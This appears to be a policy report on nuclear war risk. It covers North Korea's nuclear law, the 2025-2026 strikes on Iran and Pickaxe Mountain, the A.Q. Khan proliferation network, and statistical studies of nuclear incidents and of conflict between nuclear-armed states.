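In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that permits it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces has begun or seems imminent, and also to take the initiative in a war. If an attack endangers the nuclear command system, the law requires a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. Outsiders do not know whether that means a technical system, standing orders to commanders, or only a warning. South Korea has plans to hit the North's missiles before launch and to kill its leaders in retaliation for a nuclear attack. The law seems designed to make an attack on Kim pointless, but it also makes a false report of such an attack more dangerous.

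SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. Since 2023 North Korea has tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can fire at shorter notice than liquid-fuel ones. In September 2025 Kim said he would talk to Washington only if it stopped demanding that he disarm. An attack can no longer keep North Korea from getting the bomb, and an attack on the existing arsenal would have to destroy nearly all of it to succeed.

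### The attacks on Iran

By mid-2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to UN inspectors. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. On 12 June the board of the UN inspection agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional penetrating bombs on the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz.

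Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) traces how estimates of the damage diverged. A leaked Pentagon intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said years, and Trump said decades. The Pentagon's spokesman settled on one to two years.

Robert Johnson's objections of 1964 apply well to this attack. He had warned that an attack might miss undiscovered sites and cause only a short delay, and that the programme might be rebuilt underground. Iran had been digging at Pickaxe Mountain, about a mile from Natanz, since an explosion wrecked a centrifuge facility in 2020. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to Israeli intelligence, Iran moved centrifuges there after the June 2025 attacks. According to *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's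 Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026), some estimates put the halls as deep as 100 metres, probably beyond the reach of conventional bombs. Analysts doubt that Iran is enriching uranium there while construction continues.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and continued for months, but they did not hit Pickaxe Mountain. In July Trump announced that the United States would bomb it (*Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). By November the fighting had stopped without a peace agreement.

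### What officials said about a nuclear strike

On 1 November 2026 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson wrote that Trump "may be within days of launching a nuclear strike on Iran", with Pickaxe Mountain as the target. He cited only an unnamed "informed observer", who said Israel's prime minister was pressing for the strike. DeCamp (2026), in *Tucker Carlson Says Trump Is Considering a Nuclear Strike*, adds that Carlson expected a decision by 7 November. That date passed without a nuclear strike.

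Trump's own statements suggest otherwise. In mid-October he told Newsmax that the United States might have to attack Pickaxe Mountain, but he also said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Reuters report in Al-Monitor, *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). On the day of Carlson's post, he told a rally that "at some point we're going to have to give them the hammer" (Cole, *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons there, and soon afterwards he called an attack on the mountain "not a big deal".

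The threat to bomb Pickaxe Mountain was official and repeated, whereas the claim about a nuclear strike was commentary without public evidence. The White House's reply that Carlson had "no insight into military planning" left some room for doubt, and IBTimes UK's *White House Won't Rule Out Any Option* (2026) described it as guarded. Channel NewsAsia's *White House says no negotiations with Iran, all options on table* (2026) reported that Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, had said in August that all options remained on the table, but governments use that phrase so often that it is weak evidence of nuclear plans.

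In late November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* that two senators had asked Hegseth to abandon a new strategy on tactical nuclear weapons. The strategy gives Iranian leaders another reason to doubt Trump's assurance, although it is a general strategy and not a plan to attack Iran.

A single weapon exploding inside a remote mountain would probably kill far fewer people than the tens of millions Carlson predicted, even though the newest American bomb for such targets has up to 24 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The larger danger would be the precedent. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Cook that a strike would "lower the threshold for nuclear weapons use by others". William Alberque, a former NATO official, expected South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey to reconsider whether they needed nuclear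 weapons.

### Whose danger is it?

In these crises, it was mostly the superpowers that might have used a nuclear weapon. The American military chiefs listed a nuclear option against China before China had a bomb, and the Soviets hinted at a nuclear strike when China had very few nuclear weapons. Iran still has none. In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the Iran war had exposed the danger of a president whose traits might lead him to use nuclear weapons unwisely. This worry is reasonable whoever is president, because American law doesn't require anyone else to approve a launch.

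Defenders of preventive attack focus on long-term risk. Trump told Newsmax that if Iran had a nuclear weapon, "they would use it". No state that acquired the bomb after the United States has ever used one, but defenders need only claim that an Iranian bomb would add some risk every year. Their best example is North Korea, which the United States chose not to attack in 1994 and which now has about 60 warheads and a law that orders automatic retaliation.

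Suppose, for illustration, that a new arsenal would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war each year. An attack that delayed the arsenal by five years would avoid about a 1 in 200 chance of war. If the attack was more likely than that to start an equally bad war, it would add to the danger. An attack that prevented the bomb for 50 years would avoid almost a 1 in 20 chance, so it could be worth a greater risk. The Pentagon estimated that the June 2025 attack on Iran caused a delay of one to two years, and even that gain could disappear if the attack made Iran more determined to build a bomb.

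Blame also depends on how far back the account goes. Mao decided to build a bomb after American threats, whereas Iran breached its inspection duties before it was attacked in 2025. One defensible approach is to assign the risk to both rivals jointly, then ask which government could have reduced it by giving up the least. In 1964 that was the United States, which gave up little by leaving China alone. In 1994 the United States and North Korea could both lower the risk while giving up little, and for eight years they did. For Iran in 2025 the answer is disputed, because nobody outside its leadership knows whether it would have stopped short of a bomb.

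### How far can brinkmanship go?

Most of these crises ended in a bargain, which suggests that the leaders knew when to stop escalating. A government that wants to survive has good reason to frighten a superpower without provoking all-out war. China agreed to talks in 1969, and North Korea did so in 1994 and 2018. An international inquiry found that North Korea sank a South Korean warship in 2010, killing 46 sailors. North Korea shelled a South Korean island later that year, but neither side let the fighting grow into a war. In June 2025 Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and nobody there died.

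No government in that record both had nuclear weapons and believed it was about to fall. Iran's leaders came under heavy attack in 2026, but they had no bomb, so their conduct can't show what they would have done with one. The evidence of what they might want is weak. In October a senior Iranian lawmaker urged the government to authorise nuclear weapons if the United States attacked again, according to *Iranian lawmaker calls for nuclear response if US launches new attack* (Israel National News, 2026), but a single lawmaker does not set government policy. In November CNN reported intelligence that Iran was developing plans for a possible chemical or "dirty bomb" attack in Washington. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and cannot cause a nuclear explosion. American officials disagreed about whether the intelligence was credible, and the White House said there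 was no credible threat, according to *White House says "no credible threat" after Iran dirty bomb report* (Backus, 2026).

Chinese leaders' fear in 1969 is better evidence that a weak nuclear state can misread a threat. They expected a nuclear attack while the Soviets were arranging negotiations, but they had days to discover their mistake, while Kim Jong Un might have only minutes. If South Korean or American missiles hit his command posts, even in a strike meant to be limited, he or his officers would have to decide whether the 2022 law required them to respond with nuclear weapons.

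## The A.Q. Khan network and how nuclear technology spread

Iran and North Korea both got uranium enrichment equipment from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, which means raising the share of one rare isotope. Plants usually do this with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast. The same kind of machine makes fuel for power stations. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and from the late 1980s until 2003 he sold the technology to other governments.

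### From the Netherlands to Kahuta

In 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. According to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005), he visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week, with his employers' consent but without official clearance. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had called for a Pakistani bomb since the mid-1960s and had started a weapons programme after India defeated Pakistan in 1971. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan wrote to Bhutto to offer his help. Late that year Khan had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German centrifuge designs, because Urenco's Dutch partner wanted him to translate them.

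Dutch intelligence already distrusted Khan when his employer took him off enrichment work in October 1975. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints, since Pakistan could not make many of the parts and European companies were willing to sell them. Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in 1976, and less than two years later it enriched uranium for the first time, at Kahuta near Islamabad. A rival body, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, developed the country's first weapons.

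A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. By the mid-1980s he was reportedly ordering twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed. Western agencies apparently did not realise that he had begun exporting.

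### Suppliers and middlemen

Pakistan had moved to a faster centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus parts for the older one. He sold these first, through many of the same companies that had supplied him. Later orders were too large to fill from this surplus, so the network had new parts made.

The network's centre was Dubai, where Khan's deputy, a Sri Lankan businessman named B.S.A. Tahir, ran a front company called SMB Computers. According to CNN (2004), President George W. Bush described Tahir as the network's chief financial officer, money launderer and shipping agent. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian engineering firm for 25,000 centrifuge components. The firm later said it had thought the components were for the oil and gas industry. Laufer traces other links to Singapore, Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland and South Korea. Export controls in these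 countries were weak, and a centrifuge has about 100 parts, so no single supplier needed to know what it was helping to build.

UN inspectors in Iraq found a memo suggesting that Khan had offered Saddam Hussein's government a bomb design in 1990, and that the Iraqis had turned it down because they suspected a trap. The inspectors never established whether the memo was genuine.

### Iran

The network offered Iran help with centrifuges in 1987. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed this to its board in 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*. By 1995 Khan had reportedly shipped more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies. Pakistan's government says that nothing went to Iran after 1991, but Tahir told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for parts of the newer centrifuge in 1994 or 1995.

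The sale to Iran was probably Khan's most consequential. Iran's first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, used a copy of Pakistan's older centrifuge, and the programme grew into the one that Israel and the United States attacked in 2025. It is less clear how close the network brought Iran to a weapon. Inspectors found that the network had also given Iran a document about shaping uranium metal, a step in making a bomb. Iran said it had never asked for the document.

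In September 2005, Vladimir Putin told George W. Bush that uranium "of Pakistani origin" had turned up in Iran's centrifuges, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005), which was released in December 2025 after the National Security Archive sued for it. Both men said the finding made them nervous. Used centrifuges carry traces of whatever they once enriched, and by then inspectors had largely accepted this explanation, so the finding did not show that Pakistan had sent Iran material for a bomb. The traces did help confirm where the centrifuges had come from.

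### North Korea

The North Korean sales are the hardest to reconstruct. Khan's laboratory developed a Pakistani missile from a North Korean design, and he visited North Korea at least 13 times. Investigators suspect that Pakistan traded centrifuges for the missile technology, perhaps because it was short of foreign currency in 1996, but nobody has published proof. Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan from 1999 to 2008, wrote in his memoirs that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. Pakistan says the transfers ended in 2001, but others think they continued until 2003.

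North Korea made its first bomb with plutonium from its own reactor, so it did not need Khan for that. Khan's centrifuges gave it a second way to make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, and they are much easier to hide than a reactor. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. It is still unknown how much of that plant came from Khan's machines and how much from North Korea's own engineering and purchases, so no one can say how many of the country's roughly 60 warheads his help made possible.

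### Libya and the BBC China

Libya bought nearly everything the Khan network sold. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in 2000 it ordered parts for 10,000 of a newer type. Khan reportedly made over $100 million from Libya alone. Libya first told the IAEA that it had sought Khan's help from 1995, but its contact with the network began about ten years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

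Libya also received blueprints for a nuclear weapon, with notes in Chinese. Khan had acquired the design of the bomb that China detonated in its fourth nuclear test, in 1966, and the Libyan papers were probably copies. The supplier of Libya's uranium gas is still disputed. Some evidence pointed to North Korea, which would mean that one of Khan's customers supplied another, but investigators also suspected Pakistan.

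In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a shipment from Malaysia through Dubai to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya and found parts for 1,000 centrifuges in containers listed as used machine parts. In December Libya, which had never made any fissile material for a bomb, renounced its nuclear weapons programme and opened its records to the IAEA.

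The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* noted that Bush presented the exposure of the network as a victory for the intelligence services while they were under attack for finding no banned weapons in Iraq. The seizure probably hastened Libya's decision, but Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States seven months earlier and badly wanted an end to sanctions. The searchers also missed a container on the BBC China. It reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

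### How much Pakistan's government knew

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television and said the transfers had been his own idea. Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest. Khan later withdrew the confession and said others had made him take the blame. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him, and he died in 2021.

The government said it had known nothing, but the Taipei Times (2004) pointed out that the military controlled the nuclear programme. Military staff travelled with Khan to North Korea, and defence ministry programmes were exempt from normal export controls. In 1999 the government advertised procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Khan claimed that General Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, knew of the exchange with North Korea, but Karamat denied it. Musharraf forced Khan to retire in March 2001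 and later admitted that suspicion about Khan's exports was a critical reason, yet shipments to Libya continued for more than two years afterwards.

The Pakistani state's involvement probably differed by customer. It gained a missile from the deal with North Korea, and Khan probably could not have arranged the payment alone. Libya's money went to Khan and his partners, and no comparable benefit to Pakistan is known. Iran's case falls somewhere between, since the Iranian and Pakistani governments are suspected of having signed a secret agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1986 or 1987.

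Bush avoided criticising Pakistan's government in public because he needed its help against al-Qaeda. But he told Putin privately in 2005 that he kept asking Musharraf what Khan had said under questioning, and concluded, "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming."

### Pakistani scientists and al-Qaeda

Two other Pakistani scientists, who had no known part in Khan's sales, came closer to nuclear terrorism than he did. In August 2001 Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, both retired from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, where they ran a charity. By their own account, bin Laden told them that an allied group had obtained radioactive material, and he asked how to make a bomb. Mahmood replied that the hard part was getting fissile material. Pakistan detained both men that October at the request of the United States and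 later released them without charge. Neither was a weapon designer, and no public evidence shows that they gave al-Qaeda anything it could have used.

In September 2026 the CIA released several dozen intelligence briefs it had prepared for presidents before and just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Associated Press's *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026), officials had followed bin Laden's search for dirty-bomb materials since the late 1990s and knew of experiments with explosives by June 1999. They also reported crude work on biological agents. The briefs are good evidence that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons, but a group experimenting with dirty bombs was still far from being able to cause a nuclear explosion.

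Khan mainly sold centrifuge technology, which would have been of little use to bin Laden because an enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges and years of undisturbed work in one place. A terrorist group would have to steal fissile material or a finished weapon, or find an official willing to hand one over. The United States and Russia own most of the world's bomb-grade uranium, though militants might find Pakistan's much smaller stock easier to reach. A single crude bomb in a city could kill a hundred thousand people, well short of the 10 million deaths this report counts as a catastrophe. But the bombing could lead to a catastrophe if the country attacked blamed a nuclear-armed rival and retaliated. After a nuclear explosion in Delhi, for example, India would immediately suspect Pakistan.

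### Help from the established powers

Governments had passed on nuclear technology before Khan, and some gave more than he did. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a bomb. It sent specialists, supplied equipment for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou and promised a sample weapon. Nikita Khrushchev then changed his mind, withheld the weapon in 1959 and recalled the specialists in 1960. China finished the plant without them and used uranium from it in its first bomb.

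China in turn helped Pakistan, which shared its hostility to India. In 1983, State Department analysts concluded that China was assisting with fissile material and "possibly also nuclear weapon design" (quoted in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, 2009). Chinese diplomats had refused to give the Americans an unequivocal answer about such help in December 1982 (National Security Archive, 2004).

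Smith and Warrick, in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, describe written accounts in which Khan said that a Pakistani military aircraft left western China in 1982 with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. Khan wanted people to believe that he had served state policy, so his word alone is not enough to establish this. The Chinese notes on the Libyan blueprints support his account of the weapon design but provide no evidence about the uranium.

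Civilian programmes also helped spread nuclear technology, though less directly. President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in 1953 to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses, and the United States gave Iran its first research reactor under the programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research and that used American heavy water. Urenco, the source of Khan's technology, was also a civilian business. These governments trained people and supplied equipment that others could turn to military use, though they did not intend to spread the bomb.

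The United States also tolerated Pakistan's programme. It cut off aid in April 1979 after learning of Kahuta, but in December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes how President Reagan's envoy, Vernon Walters, confronted Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, in July 1982 with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering weapon components abroad. Zia said the information "must be true" and then denied everything. That December, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan that Zia was breaking his assurances and that Pakistan might pass sensitive technology to "unstable Arab countries". Reagan nevertheless certified to Congress in 1986 and 1987 that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which allowed aid to continue.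 Washington cut it off in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

Harder pressure might not have stopped Pakistan. State Department analysts wrote in 1981 that it "will not give up this program". When France slowed work on a plant that could have given Pakistan plutonium, the Pakistanis looked for other routes. But American officials thought export controls, which they kept trying to tighten, were delaying the programme. So American tolerance probably saved Pakistan some time and trouble, while Chinese help gave it things it would have struggled to make itself.

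### How much danger the network added

A supplier adds risk by helping a country get nuclear weapons sooner, just as a preventive attack reduces risk by delaying them. If a new arsenal carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear war each year, a figure invented for illustration, a supplier who brought it forward by five years would add about a 1 in 200 chance of nuclear war. Libya never got an arsenal, so Khan's sales there added almost no risk. Iran has none so far, though its centrifuges have already caused a war. North Korea would have built nuclear weapons anyway, but perhaps fewer of them.

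China's help to Pakistan looks more dangerous than any of Khan's sales because Pakistan still fights a nuclear-armed neighbour over territory. This is true even if the help brought the Pakistani bomb forward by only a few years.

The technology came from the established powers, through both gifts and theft, but the proliferators were largely responsible for the later sales. The Dutch and the Americans could have stopped Khan earlier, and without European technology he would have had little to sell. Yet no great power is known to have wanted him to arm Libya or Iran, and Washington had warned against that for years. The trade has also continued without him. North Korea helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

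The great powers also affected what other governments learned from Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his fate ever since as a reason to keep their weapons.

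## What incident counts and statistical studies show

Historians tend to study the most dramatic incidents, so a long list that includes minor ones is a useful check on case histories. The list that Baum and colleagues published in March 2018 has 60 entries, from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the false missile alert in Hawaii. It includes threats, contingency plans, weapons accidents and attempts by terrorist groups to obtain uranium, so many entries are not close calls in the ordinary sense. The list groups entries by how a nuclear war might have started, not by who would have fought it, so anyone comparing rivals has to sort them again.

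### Sorting the 60 incidents by rival pair

This report assigns each incident to the state that might have used a nuclear weapon and the state it would have attacked, and counts NATO members as one side. The last column includes only incidents that occurred when both sides had nuclear weapons.

| Rivals | Incidents | False alarms | Both sides armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States or NATO and Soviet Union or Russia | 28 | 13 | 26 |
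| India and Pakistan | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| United States and North Korea | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| United States and China | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union and China | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A nuclear-armed state and an opponent without the bomb | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No opposing state (accidents, terrorism, theft, the 1991 Soviet coup) | 11 | 0 | – |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 33 |

The superpowers and their allies account for 26 of the 33 incidents between armed rivals, or 79 per cent, and for 13 of the 15 false alarms.

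Classifying a few entries required judgement. The list includes the 1971 war between India and Pakistan only because a Soviet flotilla confronted the US Seventh Fleet in the Bay of Bengal, so it counts here as a superpower incident. One unclear case dates from September 2013, when Russian radar detected two missiles heading towards Syria while the United States was considering an attack there. Israel explained that it had launched them in a missile-defence test. Counting this as a Russian-American alarm would raise the superpowers' share to 14 of 15.

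*12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani 2016) is a shorter list with a similar pattern, with eight entries between NATO and the Soviet Union or Russia and two between India and Pakistan. But the list comes from the Chatham House study that Baum and colleagues also used, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Why the tally does not show shares of the risk

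Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the incidents involving the United States than of those involving other countries, because the United States is relatively transparent and well researched. The false alarm counts support this. Of the 13 false alarms between the superpower blocs, nine occurred on the American side, three on the Soviet or Russian side, and one in France. It is hard to believe that Soviet equipment gave only a third as many false alarms as American equipment. All three weapon accidents on the list are also American.

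Secrecy therefore hides Soviet incidents as well as Pakistani or North Korean ones. Complete records would probably add incidents from every country, but nobody knows in what proportion, so the superpowers' share might not fall. Delayed disclosure more clearly biases the counts against the superpowers. In 1966 a French bomber took off with a live nuclear weapon after a short circuit made a screen display a launch message, and the source cited for this incident dates from 2015. If such incidents take 50 years to become public, most of those in India and Pakistan have not yet been disclosed.

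Some of the gap is probably real, though, because arsenals kept off high alert have fewer ways to produce such alarms. That fits Perrow's theory, but reporting bias would create much the same pattern.

The incidents also vary greatly in seriousness. In one, a bear set off an intruder alarm in Minnesota during the Cuban missile crisis, the wrong klaxon sounded at an air base in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. Another is an ultimatum that President Truman said he had given Stalin over Iran in 1946, for which researchers have found no evidence. A third is Islamic State's search for "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Each counts as one incident, as does the whole Kargil war. More than a decade of North Korean threats also counts as one, while the Cuban crisis accounts for five.

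Baum and colleagues do not try to rate how close each incident came to war, because experts disagree too much. They model the rate of nuclear war by multiplying the frequency of each kind of dangerous event by the chance that it leads to nuclear use, then adding the results. The incident count gives a rough idea of the frequency but does not directly measure the chance of escalation, which may be much higher in a war across a shared border than in a dispute over a distant ally.

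### Incidents per decade of rivalry

The superpowers have also had more time to accumulate incidents. Both had the bomb from 1949, whereas India and Pakistan did not both have it until around 1990. The next table shows the number of incidents per year in which both sides were armed.

| Way of counting | Superpower blocs | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents to 2018 | 26 in 69 years, or 3.8 per decade | 3 in 28 years, or 1.1 per decade |
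| Without false alarms | 13, or 1.9 per decade | 3, or 1.1 per decade |
| Without false alarms, Cuban crisis counted once | 10, or 1.4 per decade | 3, or 1.1 per decade |
| The same, extended to 2026 | 11 in 77 years, or 1.4 per decade | 7 in 36 years, or 1.9 per decade |

The last row adds the Russian nuclear scare of 2022 for the superpowers and the crises of 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025 for India and Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists all four India-Pakistan crises. The original dataset omitted those of 2008 and 2016, although they happened before 2018 and Baum and colleagues mention the 2008 Mumbai attacks elsewhere in their paper as an example of a crisis.

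The superpowers' lead of almost nine to one in raw incidents between armed rivals becomes a small deficit when false alarms are excluded, each crisis is counted once and the totals are converted to rates per decade. The deficit depends on including the crises of 2008 and 2016, which involved little or no nuclear signalling. Without them, India and Pakistan have the same rate as the superpowers, 1.4 per decade, so the large lead still disappears. North Korea and the United States have three incidents in 12 years, or 2.5 per decade, but two of those entries each combine several threats, so the rate means little.

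### Do pairs of nuclear states fight less?

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by using databases of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The usual unit is the pair-year, one pair of states observed for one year.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that two nuclear-armed states are much less likely than other pairs of states to go to war but more likely to have lower-level disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one state has nuclear weapons, both disputes and wars are more likely. Waltz's supporters could cite the finding about war between nuclear-armed states, and his critics could cite the other two.

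Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, studied the same question with methods they consider more appropriate. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other, but Bell and Miller found no significant difference in either wars or smaller disputes. Where only one state had nuclear weapons, they found more low-level conflict but not more war. They attribute this to a state's interests expanding after it acquires nuclear weapons, which gives it more to quarrel about.

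The figure of 2.7 million was never believable, because there have been far too few wars between nuclear states to support it. A later dataset, in *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021), covers 566,221 pair-years from 1954 to 2010, but only 1,115 of them belong to nuclear pairs, and Kargil is the one clear war among these. One war in 1,115 pair-years is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly chance of war for any one pair anywhere from about 1 in 44,000 to 1 in 200. With so few cases, nuclear weapons could prevent most wars between their owners without the effect reaching statistical significance, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that they have no effect.

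*Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (Suh 2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and found that their evidence of bolder nuclear states depended on including every possible pair of states and pooling all the observations, which assumes that very different pairs are comparable. With methods that allow for those differences, the emboldening effect was no longer robust, but there was a robust deterrent effect, meaning that other states are less likely to start disputes with a nuclear-armed state. An earlier article, *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh 2022), acknowledged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's missile tests seem to support the view that nuclear weapons embolden states. Those cases don't show what Russia or North Korea would have done without the bomb.

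### Which pairs fight most

Results differ enormously between pairs of countries, which the averages don't show. Bailo and Goldsmith score each pair for each year on a scale that starts at 0 for no dispute and rises with hostility and battle deaths.

| Pair | Years observed | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 | 5.92 |
| United States and China | 47 | 1.09 | 4.50 |
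| United States and Soviet Union or Russia | 57 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| Soviet Union or Russia and China | 47 | 0.80 | 4.50 |
| All 44 nuclear pairs | 1,115 in total | 0.25 | 5.92 |
| All pairs without nuclear weapons | 513,622 in total | 0.01 | 7.00 |

India and Pakistan's average is three and a half times that of the superpowers, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no disputes. These differences support the earlier objection to counting all pairs equally.

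The scale measures conventional conflict rather than nuclear danger. Since the superpowers never scored above 4.50, the Cuban missile crisis must rank below the worst year between India and Pakistan, though few historians would rank the nuclear danger that way.

### What would have happened without the bomb?

Nuclear pairs of states have far more disputes than ordinary pairs, but that does not show that the bomb caused them, because states seek nuclear weapons when they have dangerous enemies. Bailo and Goldsmith object that earlier studies gave pairs such as Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan, although neither Botswana nor Costa Rica is likely to build a bomb or fight the other. Comparing nuclear rivals with such peaceful pairs makes the bomb look like a cause of conflict.

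They used synthetic control instead. For India and Pakistan, they built an artificial pair by combining other pairs of countries in which at most one had nuclear weapons, weighted to match the real pair's conflict record before 1990. The artificial pair's later record serves as an estimate of how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had if they had never both had the bomb. They did the same for China and India from 1988 and for North Korea and the United States from 2006.

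India and Pakistan fought more than the artificial pair did, as the stability-instability paradox predicts, but the other two pairs did not. Bailo and Goldsmith suggest that the paradox applies mainly where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, as they think Pakistan does over Kashmir. This explanation fits China and India, because neither cares intensely about their border, but it doesn't fit North Korea. Bailo and Goldsmith treat the North Korean result cautiously, since their data end only four years after the country's first nuclear test.

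The insurgency in Kashmir also weakens the result for India and Pakistan. It began in 1987, by the study's dating, before Pakistan got the bomb. If the artificial pair had no comparable uprising, the estimate of the bomb's effect may include violence that the insurgency would have caused anyway. The method could not be used on the superpowers, because there are too few years of data from before both had the bomb.

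The support Kroenig and Trager found for the paradox concerns whether a more stable nuclear balance encourages small wars, which is a narrower question than whether nuclear weapons themselves do.

Studies may also disagree because the databases leave out indirect conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of it and found that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in it. Rivals that seem to avoid fighting may be fighting through others, as the superpowers did for most of the Cold War. It is less clear how much this adds to the danger of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues consider proxy wars relatively unlikely to escalate because they do not directly threaten the nuclear states behind them.

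### Are new nuclear states more aggressive?

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009) is the most direct test of whether the length of time a state has had nuclear weapons affects how it and its opponents behave in disputes. Using several statistical models, it finds that states that have just acquired the bomb are significantly more likely to answer a military challenge with one of their own, and their opponents are more likely to answer theirs. Over time the effect reverses. If this is right, proliferation is most dangerous in its early years, and new nuclear states can become more cautious with experience.

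But the effect of nuclear experience is hard to separate from other historical changes. The superpowers' inexperienced years were also the tensest years of the Cold War, so their relations may have calmed because Europe's borders became settled rather than because they learned to manage nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan still fought in 2025 after decades of experience. One pair of countries can't disprove an average effect, but it suggests that experience is not enough when the underlying dispute remains.

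A simpler comparison suggests the opposite. A post on the political science site Good Authority compared states' yearly dispute rates before and after they got the bomb, using data to 2001. The rates fell for China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain, and rose for the Soviet Union and South Africa. The United States had no earlier years to compare. Adjusted for economic size and worldwide trends, the rate was about half a dispute per year lower for states with nuclear weapons, a result just short of statistical significance. The Soviet comparison uses only four years without the bomb, and the data for Pakistan cover little of the period since its 1998 tests.

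These findings can both be true, since a new nuclear state may get into fewer disputes but be more likely to hit back in those it has. The tendency to hit back could matter more for nuclear risk, because a dispute becomes a war only if the other side responds.

The years before a state gets the bomb may be more dangerous than the years after. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000, correcting for two possible selection effects. It found that states with active weapons programmes were more prone to crises, while having the weapons made little difference to how often crises occurred. Opponents of nuclear states also showed more restraint in using violence. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a programme might provoke conflict because a rival that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to settle its grievances by force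 before the bomb is ready, and their analysis of weapons programmes and military conflict supported this. Israel and the United States had that kind of reason to attack Iran in 2025, so a statistical link between proliferation and conflict partly measures what other states do to proliferators.

### How far the numbers can settle the question

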